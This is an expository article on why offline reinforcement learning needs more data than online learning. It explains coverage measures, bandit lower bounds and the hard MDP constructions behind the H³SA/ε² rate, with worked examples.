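# Why offline reinforcement learning is statistically harder than online learning: lower bounds from bandit problems hidden in hard decision processes

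## Fixed datasets, live interaction and what "harder" means

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequential decisions. A program, the learner, tries to find a rule for acting in an environment that maximizes its total reward over many steps. In online reinforcement learning, the learner gathers its own data by acting, observing the result, and deciding what to try next. In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, the learner receives a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes and cannot add to it. Hospital treatment records are a typical example, since nobody may experiment freely on patients to fill gaps in the data. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real-life problems are offline because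 experiments are often unsafe, illegal or costly.

Most researchers would agree that learning from a fixed dataset is harder than learning through live interaction, but it is less obvious how much harder and why. Theorists study this question by proving lower bounds, which show that no algorithm can succeed with less than a certain amount of data. Several quite different theorems are summarized as "offline is harder", and they make different assumptions about the data, so the definitions need care.

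### A machine with two shifts

Suppose a machine works two shifts before its next overhaul. At the start of each shift, its state is either good or worn, and the operator's action is to run it either gently or hard. A good machine earns 0.6 on a gentle shift and 0.8 on a hard one. A worn machine earns 0.2 on a gentle shift and nothing on a hard one. The machine starts good. A gentle shift leaves it good, while a hard shift wears it out with probability one half.

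This is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has S states, A actions in each state, a reward for each state-action pair, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. Here S and A are both 2. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon H, also 2 here. In most of the theory, the transition probabilities may change from step to step. In some papers, the process instead runs forever and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. About 1/(1−γ) steps then play the role of H.

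A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state at each step. Its value is its average total reward from the start. We can find the best policy by working backwards. In the last shift, it is best to run a good machine hard (0.8) and a worn one gently (0.2). Given those choices, running gently in the first shift yields a total of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and running hard yields 0.8 + ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 1.3. The optimal policy is "gentle, then hard", with value 1.4, even though running hard gives a higher reward in the first shift. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible, so starting hard and then acting optimally in the last shift is 0.1-optimal.

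A policy's occupancy is the probability that it visits a given state-action pair at a given step. For the optimal policy, it is 1 on good-and-gentle in the first shift, 1 on good-and-hard in the second, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each occupancy by the matching reward and adding the results gives the value again.

The backward calculation used a wear probability of one half, but a learner does not know that number. The learner has to estimate it, or at least find out whether it is below one third, in which case starting hard is the better choice for this machine.

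### The two learning problems

An online learner uses what it saw in all earlier episodes to choose the policy it runs in the next one, and after K episodes it returns a final policy. An offline learner gets the records of n episodes in which somebody else ran a behaviour policy, μ, and must return a policy from those records alone. It may not know what μ was. An online learner that has seen few hard shifts can schedule more of them, whereas an offline learner is limited to the ones in its records.

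Offline and online learning both aim to find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ, for some small δ. The sample complexity is the smallest amount of data that lets some algorithm do this on every problem in a stated class. Data is counted in either episodes or transitions, and the two counts differ by a factor of H.

Online results usually come as bounds on regret, the total shortfall against optimal play over all K episodes. These bounds convert easily into sample complexities, because a learner that returns one of its K policies at random has an average shortfall of regret divided by K. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses this step to turn a regret of order √(SAH³K) into a sample complexity of about SAH³/ε² episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is the best possible online rate for finite-horizon MDPs, and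 the offline results are compared against it. The monograph describes the online problem for discounted MDPs as still not fully solved.

### Algorithm first, worst instance second

A minimax lower bound is an amount of data below which every algorithm fails on at least one problem in the class. The underlying quantity is the minimax error with n episodes:

inf over algorithms, sup over instances, of E[v* − v(π̂)]

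Here v* is the best achievable value and v(π̂) is the value of the policy π̂ that the algorithm returns. The formula is read from left to right: someone first chooses an algorithm, and an adversary who knows the algorithm then picks the instance on which it does worst. If the order were reversed, there would be no bound. Once the adversary had picked the two-shift machine, for example, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns "gentle, then hard" would make no error on it.

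Such a bound applies to every algorithm because the proof assumes nothing about how the algorithm works. The proof needs only a set of instances that produce nearly the same data but require different policies. Any algorithm will then choose the wrong policy fairly often on at least one of these instances.

The same generality makes the bound a poor guide to any particular instance. If transitions and rewards are deterministic, one visit to a state-action pair reveals its reward and next state, and the amount of data required in the analysis by Yin and colleagues grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². In their driving example, a motorway and a city street may have the same states and actions (positions and velocities), so a bound in terms of S, A and H is the same for both, even though driving is much easier to learn on the motorway.

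In offline learning, an instance is an MDP together with a behaviour policy, and the class of instances has to restrict the behaviour policy somehow. Suppose the log of the two-shift machine contains only gentle shifts. Then no amount of such data can show whether the wear probability is above or below one third, and every algorithm fails at every sample size. A useful lower bound therefore has to state how well the data cover the relevant states and actions.

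### Three measures of coverage

Most results use one of three numbers.

Minimum occupancy, written d_m, is the smallest positive probability with which the behaviour policy visits any state-action pair at any step. The bounds in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) depend on d_m. A smaller d_m means worse coverage, so 1/d_m is the figure to compare with the other two.

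Single-policy concentrability, C*, is the largest ratio of an optimal policy's occupancy to the behaviour policy's occupancy over all states, actions and steps, with 0/0 counted as 0. State-action pairs that this optimal policy never visits do not affect C*.

All-policy concentrability is the same largest ratio taken over every policy, good or bad.

Suppose the log comes from a cautious operator who runs the machine gently in 80% of shifts, whatever its state. The first shift is hard with probability 0.2, so the machine is worn at the start of the second with probability 0.1. The occupancies in the second shift are 0.72 for good-and-gentle, 0.18 for good-and-hard, 0.08 for worn-and-gentle and 0.02 for worn-and-hard, so d_m is 0.02. The optimal policy visits good-and-gentle in the first shift, with a ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and good-and-hard in the second, with a ratio of 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6, so C*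 is about 5.6. Over all policies, the largest ratio is 0.5/0.02 = 25, at worn-and-hard, which a policy that runs the machine hard twice reaches with probability 0.5.

The table adds two other operators for comparison.

| Behaviour policy | 1/d_m | All-policy concentrability | C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle in 80% of shifts | 50 | 25 | 5.6 |
| Either action with equal probability | 8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Optimal action in 90% of shifts, the other in 10% | 200 | 100 | 1.2 |

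The near-optimal operator's log is the worst by two of the measures and the best by C*. That operator runs a worn machine hard only once in 200 episodes, which matters for evaluating every conceivable policy but hardly matters for finding one good policy.

In every problem, C* is at least 1 and at most the all-policy figure. If the behaviour policy visits every state-action pair that some policy can reach, as all three operators do, the all-policy figure is at most 1/d_m, because no occupancy exceeds 1. Chen and colleagues describe data with C* close to 1 as near-expert, for which imitating the behaviour policy may be enough.

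Because d_m is the minimum over positive occupancies only, it can misleadingly rise when the log loses information. If the cautious operator had never run a worn machine hard, that pair would have occupancy zero and drop out of the minimum, and d_m would rise from 0.02 to 0.1. All-policy concentrability would become infinite, and C* would stay at 5.6. The 2025 review by Yin and colleagues avoids this by taking the minimum over all actions in every state that some policy can reach, and requiring it to be above zero. States that no policy can reach, such as a worn machine in the first shift, do not count.

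### Where the records come from

Theorems also differ in how they assume the dataset was collected. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) distinguish two models in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. In state-action sampling, each record starts from a state-action pair drawn from a chosen distribution, and the environment supplies the reward and next state. In policy-induced data, a behaviour policy generates whole episodes from the start state.

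State-action sampling lets whoever collects the data decide that a quarter of all records will show a worn machine running hard, however easily machines wear out. In policy-induced data, that share depends on the unknown MDP. If an operator picks actions at random, a worn machine runs hard in the second shift in one episode out of eight when the wear probability is 0.5, and in one out of 400 when it is 0.01. Xiao and colleagues consider state-action sampling realistic where a simulator exists and find it hard to imagine elsewhere.

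What a lower bound shows also depends on who picks the behaviour policy. In the lower bounds that use d_m or C*, the adversary picks it along with the MDP, subject to the stated coverage, so the difficulty could come from a badly chosen log. Xiao and colleagues instead let the learner's side pick the best behaviour policy it can without knowing the MDP, and the adversary then chooses the MDP. A lower bound proved in this order shows a limit of passive data collection itself.

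### Three senses of "harder"

With these definitions, "offline is harder than online" can mean any of the following.

- The amount of data follows the same kind of formula in both settings, but a coverage factor such as C* or 1/d_m appears in the offline one and can be much larger than what it replaces.
- The amount of data grows exponentially, with the horizon when somebody must fix the behaviour policy in advance, or with the number of features (the numerical descriptors of a state and action) when the learner assumes that values are linear in them.
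- The amount of data grows with the number of states even though the learner only has to choose from a small class of candidate value functions, which map states and actions to expected future reward.

Even in MDPs small enough to list state by state, the number of episodes needed offline grows with the coverage factor. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives rates of about H³SC*/ε² episodes offline and H³SA/ε² online, so C* replaces A in the offline rate. When coverage is measured by the minimum occupancy d_m instead, the offline rate is H³/(d_m ε²), where 1/d_m is at least the number of state-action pairs that the behaviour policy can visit at any one step.

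Exponential growth in the number of samples needed is a different sort of result, because it puts even moderately sized problems out of reach. Whether it occurs depends heavily on how the data is collected. For MDPs with finitely many states, Xiao and colleagues prove an exponential sample requirement for policy-induced data, but this requirement disappears under state-action sampling.

Growth with the number of states is the least intuitive of these results, because a small function class is meant to avoid it. In ordinary supervised learning, it is enough that the class contains the right answer and the data cover the relevant cases. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) tabulates which combinations of assumptions make offline learning feasible, and several that sound generous do not. Two of the entries differ only in the data model, and the problem is solvable only in the one where the data consist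 of whole episodes.

A good behaviour policy can reverse the comparison. By the formulas of Xie and colleagues, an offline learner with C* below A needs fewer episodes than an online learner who starts from nothing. The near-optimal operator's log is an example, with C* = 1.2 and A = 2. However, an online learner who also has that operator's policy can run it and collect the same log.

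## Why a single bandit problem needs many samples

The simplest problem with a useful lower bound is the bandit, an MDP with one state and one step. The learner picks one of A actions, receives a random reward, and the episode ends. The name comes from slot machines, so researchers call the actions arms and say that the learner pulls them. Kaufmann's *Solving Pure Exploration Problems in Bandits and Beyond* gives the example of a shop with several versions of a web page. Each version is an arm, and the reward is whether the visitor buys.

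A bandit learner may aim to earn as much as possible while learning. In best-arm identification, it instead tries to name the arm with the highest average reward, and only its final recommendation counts. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) uses "pure exploration" for the wider family of problems in which a learner must answer a question about the arms. Judging the learner only by its final answer is the right way to compare offline and online learning, because an offline learner has no influence on the rewards in its dataset.

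### Two worlds that differ in one arm

Suppose a shop knows from years of sales that 55% of visitors buy on its old page. It also knows that the rate on a new page is either 50% (the low world) or 60% (the high world). It should keep the old page in the low world and switch in the high one. Either mistake loses an average of 0.05 sales per visitor, so if the shop's choice must be within ε of the best one, for any ε below 0.05, it has to work out which world it is in. A real shop would know less, but a lower bound for these two worlds also holds for every larger class that contains them.

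One visit to the new page reveals very little. A purchase is 1.2 times as likely in the high world as in the low one, and a visit without a purchase is 0.8 times as likely. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithms of such ratios. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x and the logarithm is natural. With the low world as P, it comes to 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same, and it adds up over independent observations, so n visits to the new page give 0.0204n. Visits to the old page add nothing, since its rate is 55% in both worlds.

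The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, from 1979, turns this divergence into a bound on mistakes. Let P and Q now be the distributions of the whole dataset in the two worlds. For any event E,

P(E) + Q(not E) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P‖Q)).

If E is the event that the learner recommends the new page, then P(E) is the learner's error probability in the low world and Q(not E) is its error probability in the high world. Their sum is therefore at least ½ exp(−0.0204n). For the sum to be as low as 0.1, n must be at least log 5 / 0.0204, or about 79 visits to the new page, however the learner analyses them.

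For any dataset x, the learner's recommendation is wrong in one of the two worlds, so the summed error is at least Σ min(P(x), Q(x)). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that sum is at least half the square of Σ √(P(x)Q(x)). Finally, we write the square as the exponential of a logarithm and move the logarithm inside the average. By Jensen's inequality, this does not increase the expression, so the square is at least exp(−KL). *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* uses the same last step and states the result for the larger of the two errors, which is at least ¼ exp(−KL).

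The figure of 79 is a fairly loose lower bound. The best test compares the observed purchase rate with a threshold near 55%, and by a normal approximation it needs about 265 visits to reach a summed error of 0.1. The bound is a more reliable guide to how the required number of visits grows. If the new page's rate is either 52.5% or 57.5%, which halves the gap to the old page, the bound rises about fourfold, to 317 visits, because the divergence for a small difference Δ between the worlds is roughly Δ²/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the reward. This quadratic dependence also produces the 1/ε² in the sample complexities for MDPs. Greater confidence raises the bound much less. Reducing the error in each world from 5% to 1% only doubles the original bound of 79, to 158.

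### When the log rarely contains the uncertain arm

Now suppose the shop has already collected its data, and the behaviour policy showed the new page to one visitor in 100. Each record then contributes, on average, a hundredth of the divergence, so the lower bound rises to about 7,900 records. Only about 79 of those are visits to the new page, and the rest provide no information about it. If the behaviour policy had split visitors evenly, the lower bound would be 158 records. An online learner can send every visitor to the new page, so its lower bound is 79.

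An online learner can also react to what it sees, and it might seem that this would get it below 79. It does not, because of an identity that *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (2023) uses to derive the standard bandit lower bound. For any learner with a fixed number of pulls, the divergence between its data in world 1 and its data in world 2 is

Σ over arms a of E₁[Nₐ] × KLₐ,

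where E₁[Nₐ] is the expected number of pulls of arm a in world 1 and KLₐ is the divergence of a single pull. The learner's way of choosing arms drops out. Given the same history, it picks each arm with the same probability in both worlds, so these probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) proves a related inequality that also covers learners who decide for themselves when to stop. Adaptive choice can change how many pulls each arm gets, but it cannot make a pull more informative.

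### From two arms to A arms

There are A arms, and each arm's rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. In the base world, arm 1 has mean τ and all other arms have mean 0, so τ is the gap between the best arm and the rest. A learner with n pulls must pull at least one of the other A−1 arms no more than n/(A−1) times in expectation. The adversary knows the algorithm, so it can find that arm and raise its mean to 2τ.

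In the new world the raised arm is the best one, and recommending arm 1 costs τ. The two worlds differ only in the raised arm, where each pull contributes a divergence of (2τ)²/2 = 2τ². The summed error is therefore at least

½ exp(−2τ²n/(A−1)).

To reduce the probability of choosing the wrong arm to 0.1, a learner needs about 0.8(A−1)/τ² pulls, where A is the number of arms and τ is the gap between the best arm's mean reward and the others'. For 100 arms and a gap of 0.1, that is about 8,000 pulls. In general, identifying the best arm takes on the order of A/τ² pulls, whether the learner is online or offline.

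*Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) also hides the best arm where the learner rarely looks. It divides the possible actions into N bins and compares a base world with worlds that each differ from it in one bin. With T pulls, at least half the bins receive no more than 2T/N pulls on average. For each of those bins, the divergence between the base world and the world that differs there is at most 1. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the two error probabilities in telling those worlds apart then sum to at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18.

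### What more than two alternatives add

A two-point argument can understate the difficulty. Suppose a passive log contains m pulls of each of 100 arms, only one of which is good. The good arm's average reward has to exceed the highest of the other 99 averages, which can be well above its arm's true mean by chance.

Suppose a learner must identify which of M equally likely worlds it is in, and the divergence between any two is at most K. By Fano's inequality, its error probability is at least 1 − (K + log 2)/log M. Now consider A worlds, each with a different arm of mean τ and all other arms of mean 0. Any two of these worlds differ in two arms, so with m records per arm, K = mτ². An error probability below one half then requires mτ² to be at least ½ log A − log 2. For large A, the total number of records must therefore grow at least as A log A/τ², compared with A/τ² from the two-point argument.

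Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this for logs with unequal numbers of pulls per arm in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For every m from 2 to A, every algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times √(log m/nₘ) on some instance, where nₘ is the number of pulls of the m-th least-pulled arm. They work out the best possible guess when every arm is equally likely to be the good one and bound how often that guess is wrong, instead of using Fano's inequality.

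Two-point arguments also give weak bounds when there are many separate things to learn. Imagine a chain of S shops with equal traffic, each with its own pair of pages and its own unknown better page. With n records spread evenly across the shops, a two-point argument can show an average shortfall of at most order 1/√n, because it compares only two possibilities for the whole chain. Assouad's method pairs up worlds that differ in a single shop, applies the two-point bound to each pair, and adds up the losses. The total is of order √(S/n), so reaching an average shortfall of ε takes about S/ε² records instead of 1/ε².

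Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets*, attribute a missing factor of √d in an earlier lower bound, where d is the number of features, to that bound's reduction to two hypotheses. To prove their own bound, they treat each state as a separate bandit and add the losses, weighted by how often each state occurs. Adding losses over states also makes it worthwhile to place many bandits inside one MDP.

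### Passive and active collection in a bandit

Xiao and colleagues show that passive and active data collection can differ greatly in MDPs, but they describe the two as similarly effective in bandits. The bounds above explain this similarity. A uniform behaviour policy pulls each arm about n/A times. An online learner facing the worst instance cannot do much better, since it too must pull a typical arm on the order of 1/τ² times before ruling it out.

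The remaining worst-case difference is a factor of log A, which is about 4.6 for 100 arms. Some online algorithms have regret of order √(An) over n pulls, so they need about A/ε² pulls to reach an average shortfall of ε. They avoid the logarithm by dropping arms that look poor and spending later pulls on the rest. On easier instances, where most arms are obviously bad, dropping them early can save considerably more pulls.

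"Similarly effective" also depends on the behaviour policy being close to uniform. When the log is uneven, the worst-case shortfall depends on the least-pulled arm, because that arm might be the best one. Xiao, Wu and colleagues show that this shortfall is at least of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest count of any arm. They also find that the choice of algorithm hardly matters by this standard. A greedy rule picks the arm with the highest average, a pessimistic rule first subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each average, and an optimistic rule adds one. All three come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst case.

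The pessimistic and optimistic rules behave very differently on particular logs. If the log has many pulls of a good arm and few of any bad one, the pessimistic rule picks the good arm, while the optimistic rule tends to pick a bad arm that has barely been tried. If the log covers only the bad arms well, the optimistic rule does better. An online learner could find out which arm is better with a few more pulls. Xiao, Wu and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can be optimal on every instance at once, in the sense standard for online bandits.

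Comparisons of offline and online learning can also mislead when the two learners must meet different guarantees. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) considers a bandit in which arm 1 has mean 1 and every other arm has mean 1 − 3ε. The log contains plenty of pulls of arm 1 and none of the others. A pessimistic learner correctly returns arm 1 without more data, but it cannot tell from the log whether another arm is better. To guarantee an ε-optimal choice with probability 1−δ, a learner needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² additional pulls of every other arm. Online sample complexities usually include the samples needed for such a guarantee, whereas many offline results, including those that rely on a small C*, guarantee a good policy only if the log covers one. This difference can account for part of an apparent offline advantage.

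Passive collection is efficient in a bandit because every arm is available at every pull, so anyone can plan in advance to pull each arm 500 times. With the two-shift machine, nobody can schedule 500 records of a worn machine running hard, because the machine has to wear out first.

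## Hiding many bandit problems inside one decision process

For their 2020 lower bound, Yin and colleagues designed an MDP in which chance decides which state an episode starts in and how long it stays there. The learner's actions affect neither, whereas in the two-shift machine, choosing hard shifts makes the machine worn more often. At each step in each of these starting states, one unknown action is slightly better than the rest, so every pair of state and step is an embedded bandit. There are about HS of these bandits, and a learner has to solve a large share of them to find a good policy. The resulting bound is of order H³SA/ε² episodes.

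### The hard MDP, piece by piece

Xie and colleagues use a nearly identical MDP that is easier to calculate with. It has S bandit states, one good state and one bad state, and an episode lasts 2H+1 steps. The extra states and steps change the final bound only by a constant factor.

An episode starts in one of the S bandit states, chosen uniformly at random. At each of the first H steps, it stays in that state with probability 1−1/H, whatever the learner does. With probability 1/H it moves to the good state or the bad state, where it remains until the end.

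The learner's action matters only at the moment of leaving. Most actions lead to the good and bad states with equal probability, but the one right action leads to the good state with probability ½+τ and to the bad state with probability ½−τ, where τ is a small number that the adversary sets. The adversary also picks the right action separately for each state and step, so in state 3 it may be the second action at step 5 and the fourth at step 6.

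The good state gives a reward of 1 at each of the last H steps of an episode, and all other rewards are zero. An episode that is still in a bandit state after step H moves to the good or the bad state with equal probability. Because rewards start only after step H, moving to the good state at step 1 is worth exactly as much as moving there at step H, so the difference in value between the good and bad states is the same for every embedded bandit.

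For example, with H = 10, five bandit states, four actions and τ = 0.1, there are 50 embedded bandits. At each of the first ten steps, a wrong action leads to the good state and the bad state with probability 5% each. The right action changes these probabilities to 6% and 4%. A policy that always chooses a wrong action ends up in the good state half the time and earns 5 on average, while the optimal policy earns about 5.65.

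### What one visit reveals

To learn whether an action is right, the learner has to take it and watch what happens. In nine visits out of ten in the example, the episode simply stays where it is, which it would have done under any action. The KL divergence between a wrong action's outcomes and the right action's outcomes is

(1/(2H)) × log(1/(1−4τ²)) ≈ 2τ²/H.

For τ = 0.1 and H = 10, this is about 0.00204. A visitor to the shop's new web page, whose purchase rate was either 50% or 60%, supplied ten times as much, 0.0204. Here the learner is also distinguishing 50% from 60%, but it sees the outcome only when the episode leaves the bandit state.

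### From visits to episodes

This derivation slightly simplifies the proof by Xie and colleagues. Suppose the adversary draws each bandit's right action uniformly at random from the A actions, and the learner collects n episodes using any strategy.

We can compare the real MDP with a levelled version that differs only in one bandit, say the one at state 3 and step 5, where every action has even odds. The data from the levelled version contain no information about that bandit's right action, so the learner's final choice there is wrong with probability 1−1/A, which is at least ½.

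The real MDP differs from the levelled one only when the learner takes the right action in this bandit. An episode is in a given bandit state at step h with probability (1/S)(1−1/H)^(h−1). This lies between about 0.37/S and 1/S for all of the first H steps, so n episodes bring at most n/S visits to the bandit on average. The learner has to share these visits among A actions. Averaged over which action is right, the right one therefore receives at most n/(SA) of them. Multiplying by the information per visit gives a total divergence of about

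2nτ²/(HSA).

Pinsker's inequality limits what the learner can do with this much information. The probability of any event differs between two worlds by at most √(KL/2). Xie and colleagues use 4τ²/H as a safe upper limit on the divergence per visit, which holds for τ up to 0.4. With that limit, the average probability of a wrong choice in this bandit is at least

½ − √(2nτ²/(HSA)).

As long as n is at most HSA/(32τ²), this is at least ¼.

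The same argument applies to each of the HS bandits, because the adversary draws their right actions independently and data from one bandit contain no information about another. The learner therefore gets at least HS/4 of them wrong on average over the adversary's draws and the data. At least one assignment of right actions must then make the learner's expected number of mistakes HS/4 or more, and the adversary uses that assignment.

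The remaining step is to convert wrong choices into lost reward. On each visit, a wrong action lowers the probability of moving to the good state by τ/H, and the good state is worth H, so the mistake costs τ. An episode visits any given bandit with probability at least 1/(3S). With HS/4 wrong choices, the policy's total loss is at least

(HS/4) × (1/(3S)) × τ = Hτ/12.

To make this loss equal to ε, the adversary sets τ = 12ε/H. Substituting this into the limit on n shows that every algorithm has an expected loss of at least ε on some instance unless it collects more than

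H³SA/(4608ε²)

episodes. The constant is very loose, so the formula is useful for how the requirement grows and not as an estimate for any particular problem.

In the example, n is limited to 625 episodes, so each of the five bandits at step 1 gets 125 visits. A learner that tries all four actions equally often in a state takes each about 31 times and sees it lead out of the state about three times. Three exits are far too few to distinguish 60 to 40 odds from even odds. The bandits at step 10 get fewer than half as many visits because most episodes have left by then.

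### Where each factor comes from

Counting exits gives the same rate without any inequalities. In the first half, each episode leaves its bandit state at most once, so n episodes provide at most n useful observations. These are split among HS bandits, each of which requires on the order of A/τ² observations, as in the single-bandit bound, so the learner needs about HSA/τ² episodes. A good exit yields a reward of H, so τ only has to be of order ε/H for the mistakes to add up to ε. Substituting this value of τ gives a rate of H³SA/ε².

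| Part of the MDP | Factor | Order of the bound if the part is changed |
|---|---|---|
| S bandit states, entered at random | S | H³A/ε² with a single bandit state |
| A actions, of which one is right | A | H³S/ε² with two actions |
| A separate right action at every step | H | H²SA/ε² if one action is right at all steps |
| H steps of reward after a good exit | H² | HSA/ε² if a good exit pays 1 in total |

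The 1/H exit probability does not appear in the table because its two effects offset each other. It makes each visit less informative by a factor of H, but it also lets an episode pass through up to H bandits instead of one. An episode can therefore visit a bandit at every step, while only one exit decides the episode's reward.

Yin and colleagues' proof reaches the same rate, but some of its intermediate steps are off by factors of H. They put the probability of visiting a bandit at about 1/(HS), which is roughly the probability of leaving the state at that step, when it is about 1/S. This makes the total loss order τ instead of Hτ. They also apply a standard bandit bound for a gap of τ/H, which overstates the visits needed per bandit by a factor of H because the episode usually stays in the same state, so the outcome varies much less than the bound assumes. Finally, they count only one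 bandit visit per episode. In terms of τ, their requirement is too large by H² and their loss is too small by H. These errors cancel when τ is replaced by ε, so the theorem is correct, as the calculation by Xie and colleagues confirms.

### The same rate from a different construction

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, obtain a lower bound of H³SA/ε² from an MDP in which the learner has much more control. Every episode starts in a waiting state. For about the first third of the episode, the learner can choose at each step to wait or enter a tree of states. Inside the tree, each action leads to a known branch, so the learner can steer to any leaf. At the leaf it takes one more action and moves to a good or a bad state. The two states are equally likely, except that one combination of time, leaf and action raises the probability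 of the good state by a small amount τ.

This construction uses one large bandit instead of many small ones. Each arm is a combination of an arrival time, a leaf and an action, so there are at least HSA/12 arms, and each episode pulls exactly one. The good state gives reward for at least a third of the episode, so τ must again be of order ε/H. The bound is of the order of the number of arms divided by τ², which is again H³SA/ε².

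The proof also covers learners that decide for themselves when to stop, and policies that choose at random. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues start from a reference world in which no arm is better than the rest. Whatever policy the learner returns there, it can pull at most one arm with probability above ½. If some other arm were the good one, however, the learner would have to return a policy that pulls that arm more than half the time, except with probability δ. Its data must therefore be able to reveal the change, and this takes on the order of log(1/δ)/τ² pulls of every arm. Adding up over the arms gives an expected number of episodes of at least

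H³SA × log(1/δ)/(3456ε²),

for δ up to 1/16 and ε up to H/24. The derivation with many small bandits did not produce the factor log(1/δ), because it bounded the average loss and not the probability of failure.

The agreement between the two constructions is good evidence that the rate does not depend on a detail specific to either. But the logged data would differ greatly between them. In the first MDP, a behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly at random visits every bandit as often as any other policy does. In the second, the learner stays in the waiting state only by choosing the waiting action at each step. With two actions, a uniformly random behaviour policy would still be waiting after ten steps in only about one episode in 1,000, so its log would contain very few pulls of the later arms, which an online learner can reach by repeatedly choosing to wait.

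### How the construction developed

The cubic dependence on the horizon first appeared for discounted MDPs, where 1/(1−γ) plays the role of H. As Darwiche Domingues and colleagues recount, Lattimore and Hutter proved a bound of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²) in 2012 for the number of steps at which an online learner acts poorly. Azar, Munos and Kappen published a bound of the same order in 2013 for learners that can sample state-action pairs directly and so never have to reach a state by acting. The cubic factor therefore comes from the difficulty of estimating an action's consequences when small differences have long effects, rather than from the difficulty of exploring.

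In 2015, Dann and Brunskill proved a lower bound for episodes of fixed length. Their hard MDP, based on earlier work by Strehl, Li and Littman, consists of S bandits played in parallel, with the same transition probabilities at every step. The bound is of order H²SA/ε² episodes, again with a factor of log(1/δ), but it applies only to algorithms that return a deterministic policy.

In 2017, Jiang and colleagues let the transitions change from step to step, which raised the number of bandits from S to about HS. They also assumed that the rewards of a whole episode add up to at most 1, so their bound was HSA/ε². Their MDP used waiting states, where an episode can stay before reaching its bandit. An instance needs some such device to contain a different bandit at each step and still let a single bandit outcome decide the reward.

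Yin and colleagues changed this construction in two ways. They allowed a reward of up to 1 at every step and doubled the length of the episode, so that a good exit yields a total reward of H instead of 1, which supplies the missing factor of H². They also removed the waiting states by letting the bandit states themselves persist, a change they call crucial for their offline bound. If an episode waits elsewhere and then plays one of HS bandits, it visits each with a probability of only about 1/(HS), compared with about 1/S when the bandit states persist. Both versions need the same number of episodes, but a bound stated in terms of the minimum occupancy d_m would therefore lose a factor of H in the version with waiting states.

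Jin and colleagues claimed in 2018 that regret over K episodes must be at least of order √(H³SAK) when transitions vary by step, but they only sketched the argument. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues gave a complete proof using their tree.

Chen and colleagues gave a new proof in 2026 with a simpler MDP made of S/2 separate pairs of states. In each pair, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives none and can't be left. At each step, the learner falls from the rewarding state to the other with probability close to 1/H, and the right action lowers that probability by an amount of order ε/H². The construction needs no second half, since the learner earns more by staying longer in the rewarding state. Each visit to the right action provides information of order at most ε²/H³, and an episode starts in any given pair with probability 2/S. The learner again needs on the order of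 H³SA/ε² episodes. The paper's regret bound holds for any number of episodes K and is capped at HK, the largest possible regret.

### When transitions are the same at every step

In the hard MDP, knowing the right action for state 3 at step 5 does not help in choosing an action at step 6. Many real processes are more regular. If a machine is equally likely to wear out in every hard shift, records from the first shift also help predict wear in the second. Theorists call transitions time-homogeneous or stationary when their probabilities are the same at every step.

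In a time-homogeneous version of the construction, each bandit state has one right action for all steps. The same total number of exits is now spread over S bandits instead of HS, so the learner needs about SA/τ² episodes. Mistakes lose as much reward as before, because a learner that picks the wrong action in a state now does so at every step. With τ of order ε/H, the bound becomes H²SA/ε². This is lower by a factor of H, or roughly a tenth as many episodes in the example with H = 10.

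This saving is also possible offline. Yin, Bai and Wang (2021), in *Near-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Double Variance Reduction*, prove a lower bound of order H²/(d_m ε²) episodes for stationary transitions, using a variant of the 2020 construction. They also give an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier algorithm for the stationary case needed a factor of H³, the same as for transitions that vary by step. This was partly because steps of the same episode depend on each other, which makes it harder to analyze records pooled from different steps.

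The result also fits the older bounds for discounted MDPs, which are usually stated for stationary transitions and measure data in steps instead of episodes. Order H² episodes contain order H³ steps, which is consistent with the 1/(1−γ)³ in those bounds. Comparing two published rates therefore requires checking both the unit of data and whether transitions may change over time, since either can account for a factor of H unrelated to offline learning.

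### Why the bound applies to online learners too

The derivation also holds for a learner that chooses each action based on everything it has seen, because no step assumed that the data were fixed in advance. The proof used only the fact that the visits to a bandit, summed over its A actions, average at most n/S. An online learner can choose which actions to try in a bandit, but no policy can change the average number of visits, because the starting state is random and every action leaves a bandit state with probability 1/H.

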